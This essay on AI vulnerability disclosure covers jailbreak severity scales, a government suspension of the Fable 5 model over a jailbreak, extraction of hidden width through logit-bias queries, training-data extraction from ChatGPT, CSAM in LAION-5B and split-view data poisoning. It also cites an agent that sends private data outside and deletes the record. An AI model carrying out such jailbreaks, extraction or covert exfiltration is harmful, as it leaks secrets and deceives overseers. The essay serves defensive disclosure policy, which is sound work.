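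Depth, which has no counterpart in the CJS draft, records whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, for a longer conversation, or for an agent carrying out a long task by itself. Hayum, citing Fable 5's model card, reports that the UK's AISI had a jailbreak working for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend it to longer tasks with an agent. A jailbreak that fails after the first answer is much less useful for attacking a company's network, which takes many steps.

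Hayum gives no numbers and no rule for combining the four axes, so two officials could agree on each axis and still disagree about the overall grade. He does link the grade to a range of responses, from patching the jailbreak, to wider corrections to the safeguards, to identity checks for users, to cutting off public access. The government could also help likely victims strengthen their defences, an option that a developer grading its own model might not consider.

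The bug bounty platform 0DIN has a scale that does produce a number. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

where BV is the share of tested developers whose models the jailbreak affects, BM the share of tested models, RT the share of subjects to which it can be adapted, and FD the average fidelity of the outputs. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 developers and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and averages 80% fidelity. It scores 6.95.

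The formula gives more than a third of its weight to how widely the flaw transfers, which neither Anthropic's axes nor Hayum's axes measure separately. Transfer determines how many developers need a warning, so it belongs in the record. But the formula has no term for capability gain, so a jailbreak that made every model recite harmless facts from a tutorial could score near 10.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

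Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9, 2026. A small group of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, which had much stronger ones. Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the US government. CNAS says officials heard that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

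On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that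 recalling a product over a narrow jailbreak would, as a general standard, stop nearly all releases of advanced models.

The government's account is much less detailed. CNAS reports that the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". That suggests Anthropic had a chance to act first, which is hard to reconcile with its complaint about vague, verbal evidence. Neither account says when Anthropic first learned of the technique, so it isn't possible to tell whether the company was slow to act.

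Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon. It then disclosed a detail missing from its first statement: in one case, Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic had tested other models on the same material. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

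Based on these results, the Amazon finding would have a capability gain of zero and a grade of CJS-0. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new safeguard classifier with the government's help, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. However, the classifier also wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variants.

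The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after almost three weeks. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The evidence favours Anthropic's low grade, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also judged the jailbreak minor at most, but acknowledged very limited knowledge of the specifics. Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could match what Fable did in the report, but not what the same technique would have produced on harder software, which a government worried about Fable's unusual abilities would want to know. Anthropic says the technique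 exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published the tests behind that claim.

Its description of the behaviour as routine defensive work is also a little generous, since Anthropic's post introducing the CJS scale lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers should block. The two positions are compatible only if the grade depends on what an output adds to existing tools, regardless of its category. The CJS scale works this way, but no such scale was public when the government had to decide.

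Outside tests offer some further support. In its July leaderboard announcement, FAR.AI reported that 1,500 attacks per model had found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning one that succeeds on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. The new classifier was in place by then, and the attacks combined publicly documented techniques. The same search found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that one got that model to help with cyberattacks, so a failed search is weak evidence of safety.

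With a shared scale, both sides might have argued only about capability gain and known which tests to run, but the scale couldn't have given them the results on the first evening. An official with only the Amazon report would have had to guess the score for capability gain, and might reasonably have guessed high.

### Who should do the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade reports about their own models, often by unpublished criteria. Developers like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, and admitting to a universal jailbreak undermines that advertising. Gleave adds that developers dispute severity with FAR.AI and set repair dates without consulting it, even though it tests models for many of them before release.

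This establishes a motive and some bad experiences, but not how often developers grade too low, and no public set of cases exists from which anyone could work that out. Finders also have a motive to exaggerate, since a severe finding brings more money or attention. SecurityWeek reports that when the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got sensitive information out of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, because a real one would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders had only its statement and screenshots to judge by.

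The CJS draft is a partial answer because it makes the axes public. But Anthropic drafted the scale after a damaging dispute, and applying it would settle that dispute in Anthropic's favor. Techzine describes the company as trying to write the rules for the whole industry. The zero-uplift rule is defensible, since blocking what every scanner can do protects nobody. But Anthropic has a plain interest in the rule, which is a good reason for someone else to check the baseline.

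Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to tell whether a report qualifies as high severity. *CyberDualEval* (2026) provides a concrete example, grading a model's output on four levels by how much work an attacker would still have to do. Code that only crashes a program is at the lowest level, because it would take an expert exploit developer to turn it into an attack. Code that gives access to a company's internal network services ranks higher, even if the attacker has to combine it with something else. Using these levels for the Amazon report would have separated a demonstration that crashes a program from one that takes control of it. Anthropic's public account doesn't make that distinction.

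Publishing the rubric might help attackers if it listed the exact outputs that worry experts. That is a reason to keep the test questions secret, especially in biology, but the descriptions of each level can still be public. Government graders wouldn't necessarily be more open. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House discussed a framework for evaluating models' cyber risks with OpenAI and Anthropic and doesn't plan to release the details.

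A finder who disagrees with a grade also needs a way to appeal it. Cattell and colleagues proposed a panel for reports that a developer rejects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a similar process for severity, in which an independent expert applies the published rubric. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to override the expert, and published totals would include the override. In the long run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to do all the grading, with a rubric that every major developer has helped to write.

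The published overrides are the best part of this plan because they would provide the now-missing evidence of under-grading. Delay is the main practical difficulty, since an expert may need days to reproduce a jailbreak. Meanwhile, a developer could take any easy, reversible step that the higher grade would warrant, such as a temporary classifier block, and leave drastic steps until the appeal is over, unlike in the Fable 5 case, where the drastic step came first.

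### What a cyber scale leaves out

Both new scales cover only cyberattacks. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the Forum's framework as a common way to measure attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's axes don't carry over well to biology. A technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores zero for breadth. A jailbreak that produced one complete set of instructions for a dangerous pathogen would be just as narrow, but it could still be very dangerous. The baseline is also harder to test in biology. Anthropic could run eight other models on Amazon's material and compare the results, but finding out whether biological instructions would help someone may take dangerous laboratory work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for shared rubrics in other catastrophic domains and point to BioTIER as a possible starting point for biology.

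The CJS draft leaves out privacy altogether. If a prompt makes a model repeat a stranger's medical history from its training data, the draft would give the finding a zero because an attacker gains no hacking ability. The harm depends instead on facts such as how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns and whether anyone can identify them. A flaw that reveals a model's secret design would probably get a zero as well. The Forum says to treat a zero as a matter for other rating systems, which helps if the developer has one.

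Agents can also leak data through their actions, not just through what they write. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale from L0 to L6 that grades the worst action an agent actually took. At L0, the agent does only what its user asked or refuses the attacker's instruction. In an L6 example, the agent sends private content to an outside address and then deletes the record of sending it. On the AgentDojo test set, one defence stopped every attack by the usual pass-or-fail measure but still let through an action outside the agent's permitted scope. A panel of AI judges mostly reproduced the grades but tended to miss chains of actions that grew worse step by step, so developers shouldn't leave this grading to a model alone.

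A single report can involve several of these harms. For example, a jailbreak might unlock routine hacking help and also expose customers' records. The developer should grade each harm separately and base the schedule on the highest grade, because averaging in a zero for the hacking help would understate the severity of the leak.

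## Handling evidence that reveals a model's design

A flaw that exposes a secret design would probably score zero on the new cyber scales, but the report about it may still need protection. The developer may want to keep the whole report confidential, but whether that is reasonable depends on what each line reveals.

Some lines in a report may contain trade secrets, which are facts that are valuable because competitors don't know them, such as a model's size. Other lines may help an attacker, such as the exact queries that copy part of a model through an interface that is still open. The rest may only embarrass the developer. For example, a line saying that the developer ignored two earlier warnings wouldn't help a competitor build a model or an attacker copy one, but it may be what customers most need to know.

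The only good reasons to restrict evidence are to protect trade secrets and to avoid helping attackers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI gave much the same two reasons, competition and safety, for publishing almost nothing about GPT-4's design. A developer that wants a passage withheld should be able to explain what a competitor could build or what an attacker could do with it. That explanation also suggests when the restriction should end, because a query is much less dangerous to publish once it no longer works.

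### How output scores reveal a model's width

Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone with ordinary paid access could learn the *hidden width* of several commercial models, which is the number of values a model passes to its final layer. This design detail was secret, and it interests competitors because width often increases with a model's total size.

A language model writes one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose the next token, its final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of hidden values. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the length of the hidden list, called the hidden width, is usually only a few thousand in language models.

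A toy model with a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens shows why this matters. Its final layer uses a fixed rule to compute each score from the two hidden values, *x* and *y*. The table shows the results for three prompts.

| Token | Rule | Prompt 1 (*x* = 1, *y* = 2) | Prompt 2 (*x* = 3, *y* = 1) | Prompt 3 (*x* = 5, *y* = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *x* | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | *y* | 2 | 1 | 5 |
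| C | *x* + *y* | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | *x* − *y* | −1 | 2 | 0 |

An outsider sees only the scores, not the rules or the hidden values. The scores for prompt 3 are exactly twice those for prompt 1 plus those for prompt 2. The scores for any further prompt are also a weighted sum of those for prompts 1 and 2, because the model has only two hidden values to vary. However many prompts the outsider tries, only two columns of scores will be independent, which shows that the hidden width is two.

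In general, let Q be the matrix of scores with one column per prompt, W the final layer's weights, and H the hidden values for all the prompts. Then

Q = W · H

and the number of independent columns in Q, its *rank*, can't exceed the hidden width h. The rank equals h if W and H both have rank h, which is very likely once the outsider has tried more than h varied prompts.

Computers round their numbers, so real columns never combine this neatly. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much each independent direction contributes to the scores and looked for the point where the contributions drop sharply. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came almost exactly at that number. On GPT-2 Small, which has an official width of 768, they got 757 and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

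Commercial services didn't give users the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities, a rescaled version of the scores, for the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a bonus, called a *logit bias*, to tokens of their choice. An outsider could give four tokens a large enough bonus to push them into the visible five, compare them with the token that originally ranked first, and subtract the bonus. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary rebuilt the list, so two features that each had legitimate uses together exposed the model's width.

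### What the researchers recovered and what they withheld

Carlini and colleagues inferred the widths of five OpenAI models, the only production models they could get permission in advance to test. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
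| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not attempted) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate, not attempted) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate, not attempted) |

For ada and babbage, they also recovered the final layer's weights almost exactly, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. They saw no obvious way to recover a second layer, and no immediate practical consequence of knowing the final one. The attack therefore leaked proprietary information, but far less than the whole model.

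The companion post to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which has the same title, gives the timeline. The researchers had the basic idea in 2020, realised in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services, and built a working version in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several popular ones that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked there. After a standard 90-day period Google changed its interface, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The paper came out later that month.

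"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports the widths of three older OpenAI models because OpenAI had retired them and disclosure could no longer do harm. At OpenAI's request, it omits the widths of two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers chose not to extract those two models' final layers, and they deleted all data from the attack. They published the method, arguing that the vulnerability existed whether or not they reported it and that malicious actors would probably find it too.

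This is a good example to follow, though the circumstances were unusually favourable. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind and one member worked at OpenAI, so they had colleagues at both of the main companies that needed to make changes. A company may not give an independent finder permission in advance or tell them whether a number is right.

Google and OpenAI mitigated the attack by limiting requests that combined log-probabilities with a logit bias. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack is about ten times cheaper with both, so separating them makes it more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias and was never exposed to this attack. Another option was to disguise a model's width by adding dimensions filled with random noise. In a demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 values wide.

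Limiting those requests prevents only one kind of leak. *What do your logits know?* (2026) examines another, in which a model's highest output scores reveal information that isn't in its answer. Using only the top 20 scores, simple classifiers could predict, better than chance, many attributes that the query didn't cover. A developer that has hidden its model's width should therefore not assume that the scores it still returns are harmless.

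Carlini and colleagues' promise to withhold GPT-3.5's width couldn't keep it secret, because another team independently found the same weakness. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), published in the same month, estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096, at a cost of under $1,000. Carlini and colleagues couldn't publicly confirm or correct that figure without breaking their agreement with OpenAI. Withholding the number was still reasonable, since an estimate is less useful to a competitor than a confirmed value.

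### Splitting the evidence in two

Deleting the data protects the developer but leaves nothing for anyone to check later. The alternative is to keep a public version of the evidence and a restricted one. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025), a study of 41 ways language models can turn untrusted input into harmful plans or code, describes such a split in some detail.

Schwarz's public set contains the test protocol, cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules, summary figures and notes on what he removed. Where a model had produced something close to a working attack, he replaced the system calls, file paths and credential locations with neutral placeholders but kept the steps in order. The restricted set contains the full transcripts and a list matching models to providers. It is available to affected providers for repair and retesting and to peer reviewers in confidence, but neither may pass it on.

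The notes on removals are the most useful part for an ordinary reader because they show where the gaps are. The placeholders are less reassuring, since the order of the steps may be the hard part of an attack and a skilled reader could fill in a missing file path. Restricting the list of models and providers is also odd when the public paper names the models it tested. An independent researcher who is neither a reviewer nor an affected provider has no right to see the full transcripts, so the people best placed to challenge the results may be unable to do so.

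Schwarz's study excluded model extraction, so the split needs adjusting for reports about a model's design. Peer reviewers need the transcripts to judge whether a model produced harmful code, but they don't need GPT-3.5's width to judge the method in Carlini and colleagues' paper, because they can check it on open models whose widths are public. In such a case, only the developer needs the secret value, and the public set can include the mathematics, the tests on open models, the cost and the dates.

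### Proving that nobody changed the file

A restricted file raises an obvious suspicion, which is that the finder could quietly improve it after a dispute begins. Schwarz's answer is a *cryptographic commitment*, which he says he can give to reviewers and affected providers so that auditors can confirm they all received the same unmodified data. A common way to make one is

c = H(r, file)

Here H is a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same string. The value r is a long random number the finder generates for this file alone. The finder publishes c when sending the report and keeps r and the file private. Months later, the finder can give both to an auditor, who recomputes the hash and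 compares it with c.

A match shows that the finder had this exact file when c appeared. The date is only as reliable as its record, so the finder should send c to the developer or post it somewhere neither of them controls.

A match doesn't show that the file's contents are true, because a finder can commit to an invented transcript or one that leaves out 50 failed attempts. It also doesn't show who made the discovery, because anyone with a copy of the file can commit to it. A dishonest finder could also publish commitments to several contradictory files and later reveal only the one that proved right. The developer can prevent this by recording a single commitment for each report at the start.

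The random value r stops people from guessing the file's contents. For example, the file might be one line giving a model's hidden width. Without r, an outsider could hash that line for every width up to 100,000, which takes a laptop less than a second, and see which result matches c. In practice far fewer guesses would do, since the early LLaMA models used only four widths, from 4,096 to 8,192. If r is 256 random bits, the outsider would have to guess those too, which isn't feasible.

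Long files need r as well. If the public version of a transcript differs from the restricted one only by a few placeholders, an outsider can try likely words in the gaps and test each guess against c. The finder must store r safely, because nobody can check the commitment without it. Giving r a fixed length prevents arguments about where r ends and the file begins.

Carlini and colleagues could have used a commitment for the GPT-3.5 widths. They would have published the commitment c in the paper, kept one line of text and r private, and revealed both once OpenAI had retired the models. Readers could then have checked the withheld numbers, along with Finlayson and colleagues' estimate. As it is, readers have to trust that the numbers were right.

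### Choosing who sees the evidence, and where

The simplest choice is a redacted report. It gives a coordinator enough to decide whom to warn, and another developer enough to decide whether its own interface has the same features, but the engineer who has to reproduce the flaw needs more detail. The finder has to delete the secret text from the file itself, because a black box drawn over it may leave the words underneath.

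That engineer needs the full file, which the finder can encrypt with the developer's public key so that only the developer can open it. The finder should check the key through a second channel, since an impostor could supply a false one. Encryption protects the file in transit, but not after someone opens it and can copy it into a ticket system or an email.

Sometimes the developer holds secret evidence that the finder has never seen. For example, a developer might reject a report by saying that the extracted width is wrong, but refuse to reveal the right one. An independent reviewer could then inspect the model's configuration on the developer's premises, using the developer's computer, and leave with only a verdict. Cattell and colleagues' proposed appeal panel would look at confidential data on similar terms. However, the reviewer sees only what the developer chooses to show. The developer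 could reduce doubts about the configuration file by committing to it before the reviewer arrives, although this still wouldn't prove that the file describes the model customers use.

A developer can also give a trusted tester standing access. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Its researchers, like their US counterparts at CAISI, look for vulnerabilities and help the companies strengthen their defences. A tester with this access can examine a flaw in context without anyone having to compile and send dangerous evidence.

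Standing access works well for repair, but the public learns only what the tester may publish. The institute describes the collaborations as voluntary, and its announcement doesn't include the terms of access or a procedure for handling disagreements with a company about a finding. A finder outside the arrangement benefits only if the tester agrees to check outside reports. This would be useful because the tester could confirm a disputed width or weight without revealing it to the finder.

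Under controlled coordination, one flaw may require several kinds of access. The coordinator might receive a redacted report and the developer's engineers an encrypted file, with an inspection only if the two sides disagree. Non-disclosure agreements and legal duties of confidentiality may further limit which kinds of access are possible.

### When the recipient pastes the report into a chatbot

Even an encrypted report can leak if its recipient asks an AI service to summarise it. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, raised this problem in April 2026 in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. He worried that AI companies add prompts to their training data, so that an embargoed report might help another user of the same service find the flaw. He asked how long this would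 take and whether embargoes should be shorter.

Greg Dahlman replied that training is too slow for this to be the main concern. Most providers collect data from non-enterprise users by default, but the list allows an embargo of at most 14 days. He thought even 90 days was probably too short for a new model to learn the secret. Stanley later summarised other feedback that put the delay at around six months. He had also heard that some enterprise licences promise to keep one customer's data away from others, but he didn't trust every provider to have the same delay or to keep such promises competently.

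Jacob Bachmeyer took a stricter view. He would allow AI help with an embargoed flaw only if the model runs on the user's own machine, and would treat any use of a cloud service as breaking the embargo. He was concerned about theft, not training. If people routinely paste secret reports into cloud services, those services become very attractive targets for attackers, and a six-month training delay does not stop anyone from stealing the stored prompts.

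Bachmeyer is right that storage is the more immediate risk, but a complete ban would be hard to enforce. Stanley reported that developers were already using public AI services on embargoed reports to cope with the volume, and that many resisted being told to stop. Jeffrey Walton pointed to Anthropic's advice that defenders use models to sort reports, remove duplicates and draft patches, which are all sensible uses that require giving the model the report.

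Some participants doubted that the secrecy was worth the trouble. Clemens Lang of Red Hat said that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Willy Tarreau had largely given up on embargoes and instead released fixes quickly and left unneeded detail out of the public notes. Dahlman objected that the way a flaw is found matters, since a search using a small model on a home computer is much easier to repeat than one costing tens of thousands of dollars. Stanley ended up telling colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary and to be careful with shared AI services when they do use one.

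These arguments concern ordinary software bugs, and the reassuring ones apply poorly to a model's design. A software bug loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the patch, so a six-month delay may be long enough. A model's width or training method can stay valuable for as long as the model is in use, and a later model trained on the report could still reveal it. An engineer who pastes evidence about one company's model into another company's chatbot also sends the trade secret directly to a competitor, a risk that software projects rarely face.

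The terms can differ even within one service. According to an August 2026 entry in the Apache Software Foundation's review of generative AI tools, xAI can train on content from people who use Grok without logging in, and only logged-in users can opt out. Opting out of training doesn't necessarily stop a service from storing the prompt. Someone handling restricted evidence should therefore use a local model, or a service that the evidence's owner has approved and whose contract covers both training and storage. The redacted version is enough for many tasks.

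Coding assistants pose a separate risk because they can read files that nobody has pasted anywhere. Dahlman thought they were probably riskier than training. He quoted a statement that the coding tool Cursor's agent could read files without confirmation unless the user had listed them in an exclusion file. An extracted weight matrix is safest on a machine that runs no such assistant.

### Trade secrets and outside checks

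Hiding a model's design also makes it harder for customers to check what they are paying for. Finlayson and colleagues show that the pattern linking a model's output scores works as a signature. With enough scores, a customer could tell which model a service is running, detect an unannounced update, or find out whether a company is passing off someone else's open model as its own. They would rather developers treated this leak as a feature, and they found no obvious way to prevent it without drastically changing the model's architecture or making the interface much less useful.

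This signature helps a finder who is trying to reproduce a flaw and often can't otherwise tell whether the developer has changed the model in the meantime. But it also reveals the model's hidden width, which the developer never agreed to publish. A competitor might well collect the thousands of scores needed to learn it, though few customers would.

A developer could instead meet most of the need by giving every version of a model a public identifier, logging each change, and letting a trusted tester collect the full scores to confirm that the identifier is accurate. Customers would then have to rely on the tester's honesty, which is worse than measuring for themselves but better than relying on the developer alone. A developer that closes the interface without offering an alternative has a weaker case for secrecy, because it has removed a check on its own conduct along with the leak.

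Developers' interest in secrecy also weakens with time. OpenAI had no evident objection to publishing ada's width once the model was retired, and the same could apply to most withheld design details. The finder and the developer can agree at the start that a withheld value can be published once the model is retired, unless the developer shows that a current model uses the same value.

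## Handling dangerous, illegal or personal training data

Encryption and redaction keep other people from seeing the evidence, which is enough for secret designs because the finder may lawfully hold it. This isn't always enough for training data. A finder who saves an abuse image as proof may be committing a crime, and one who saves leaked phone numbers is holding other people's private data. By contrast, *poisoned data* (examples that an attacker plants so that models trained on them misbehave) may vanish unless the finder saves it. Hazardous technical material, such as research on dangerous pathogens, is often lawful to hold but risky to pass on.

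### Illegal images

Longpre and colleagues warn that reports of child sexual abuse material can involve strict liability, meaning that someone can commit the offence without intending any harm. In the United States, possessing or sending such images is a federal crime. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the law also covers stored data that someone could convert into an image, so an encrypted copy would probably count. The federal statute applies to people who possess the material knowingly, so 404 Media overstates the law when it says that even accidental possession is a crime. However, a finder who recognises an image and files it as evidence does possess it knowingly.

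The law therefore rules out most of the usual ways to document a flaw. The finder can't send the developer the output or use a cryptographic commitment, which requires keeping the file. Measuring a success rate is even riskier, because someone who runs a prompt 20 times to see how often an image generator produces abuse images may commit a new offence each time it does.

A few organisations have permission to examine child sexual abuse material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) can view and verify images, and the UK's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) works under an agreement with the Crown Prosecution Service. Anyone else should stop at the first sign of such material and report its web address to one of them or to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports in the US. 404 Media found it unclear how the law treats links to illegal images,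 so keeping a private list of addresses is unwise. The finder can keep the name of the dataset or model, the date and the report's reference number.

FLARE-AI blocks the normal submission of such reports and explains which authorities to contact. This protects the finder and the recipients, but the developer may not learn that its model has a problem. Child safety experts suggested a second, sanitised report that would name the affected model and state that someone had flagged a risk, without including prompts, images or free text. Longpre and colleagues' design doesn't include this second report, but it would be worth adding because a developer can start its own checks knowing only which model was flagged.

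Developers can also search for known illegal images without receiving copies of them. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of such images. A developer hashes its own files and deletes any file whose hash matches one on a list. An exact hash, such as MD5, misses an image that someone has resized or altered by one pixel. A *perceptual hash*, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, reflects what the picture looks like, so it can still match after small changes, but it occasionally matches an innocent picture. Neither kind detects a new image that no organisation has listed.

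### The LAION-5B case

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion image URLs with captions. The index contained no pictures, so anyone training a model had to download them from the original websites. Developers used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of image generators.

People had suspected problems in the dataset well before the systematic search of 2023. In August 2022, someone reported an entry to Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models. Seven months later, a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead and the entry gone. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023. That September, after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began his search.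 He published the results in December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), where CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.

Thiel's team never viewed the images. Thiel explained in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that he began with entries LAION's own filter had rated as probably unsafe. He sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images. PhotoDNA accepted about five queries a second by default, so checking the whole index would have taken about 37 years. He therefore used confirmed matches to choose related entries to check, and ran software from Thorn, a child safety group, to look for images that were not on any existing list. Staff at C3P verified matches and removed errors. He also compared exact hashes in the dataset with a list from NCMEC.

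The search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. About 30% of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked. His "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, the day before Stanford published. After consulting Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) added in its notice that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of such data. When it later announced a cleaned dataset, LAION (2024) complained that it had learned of the study from Bloomberg only the day before publication, although Stanford had known about the links for weeks or months.

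The complaint is fair, because a private warning would have let LAION withdraw its index earlier. Stanford had reported the addresses to NCMEC and C3P, which could work to get the images taken down, but only LAION could withdraw the index. The slow answer to the 2022 report was a reason to give LAION a short deadline, but Stanford should still have warned it.

Cleaning the index posed another problem. If LAION deleted only the illegal links, anyone could compare the old and new versions to produce a directory of abuse images. Thiel concluded that hosts should stop offering the LAION datasets for download. LAION spent eight months preparing Re-LAION-5B, using hashes from three sources.

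| Source of hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links, presumably because some matched more than one list. Nobody at LAION had to open a link. To hide the suspected links, LAION removed about 65 million entries in all, chosen using caption keywords and its filter for unsafe images, so only about one in 29,000 of the removed entries is a suspected illegal link. An organisation with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which entries were illegal.

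LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential abuse material, while Thiel considered his own count too low. LAION's figure covers only material that its partners knew about by July 2024, and LAION expects that many of the links are dead. A model trained in 2022 may have learned from images whose links have since stopped working, so the figure is more useful for judging the danger of the index than for judging the models trained on it.

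### Memorised personal data

A language model can repeat parts of its training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages from the early model GPT-2, each of which had appeared in just one training document. They had to confirm the matches by hand. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated that step and tested much larger models, including ChatGPT.

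OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers combined four public training sets into a nine-terabyte collection and searched it for the model's outputs. They counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. They chose that length after comparing the collection with news articles written later. Apart from quotations, they found no chance overlap longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that number.

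This test rarely gives false alarms but misses a lot. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, compared with 70 in their own collection. A developer that holds the real training data can check far more reliably, so a finder needs only enough evidence to justify the check.

Nasr and colleagues spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 different passages of training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they examined for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. They estimated that an attacker with a larger budget could recover around a gigabyte of text, assuming ChatGPT behaves like GPT-Neo, a much smaller open model. Their statistical lower bound was 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences.

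The researchers found the flaw on July 11, 2023, and told OpenAI on August 30, which began the 90-day wait. They also shared their findings with the developers of the other models they studied. In early August, other people had independently discovered the trick behind the attack, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but they didn't realise that the strange output was training data. The 90-day wait therefore mainly kept the explanation of the flaw secret, rather than the method.

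A finder in this position should collect as little personal data as possible. Beyond the usual details of a report, the developer needs only a few passages to confirm the match. Impersonal text is often enough. The longest passage Nasr and colleagues recovered, for example, was a website's terms of service. If the report is meant to show that private details leak, the finder can encrypt a small sample for the developer and delete it once the developer has confirmed the problem. Replacing each phone number with a plain hash wouldn't protect it, because someone could guess numbers and check them against the hash, just as they could with a model's width. The developer then has to determine whether the law requires it to notify regulators or the people affected.

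It is risky to treat the flaw as repaired once ChatGPT refuses the reported prompt. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages that it had already revealed, and it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A sibling model with less chat training, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75%. Training ChatGPT to behave like an assistant had made the memorised text harder to reach without removing it, so a developer who tested only the chat version could easily have declared it safe.

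### Poisoned data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could get planted examples into the datasets that developers use. In the first, *split-view poisoning*, the attacker changes a picture after the dataset's maintainer has indexed its address, which is possible because domain names expire and anyone can then buy them. With $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a smaller relative of LAION-5B, or about 40,000 images. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of any of the ten datasets in the study, depending on the dataset. Existing poisoning attacks on similar datasets often needed to control only 0.01% of the data.

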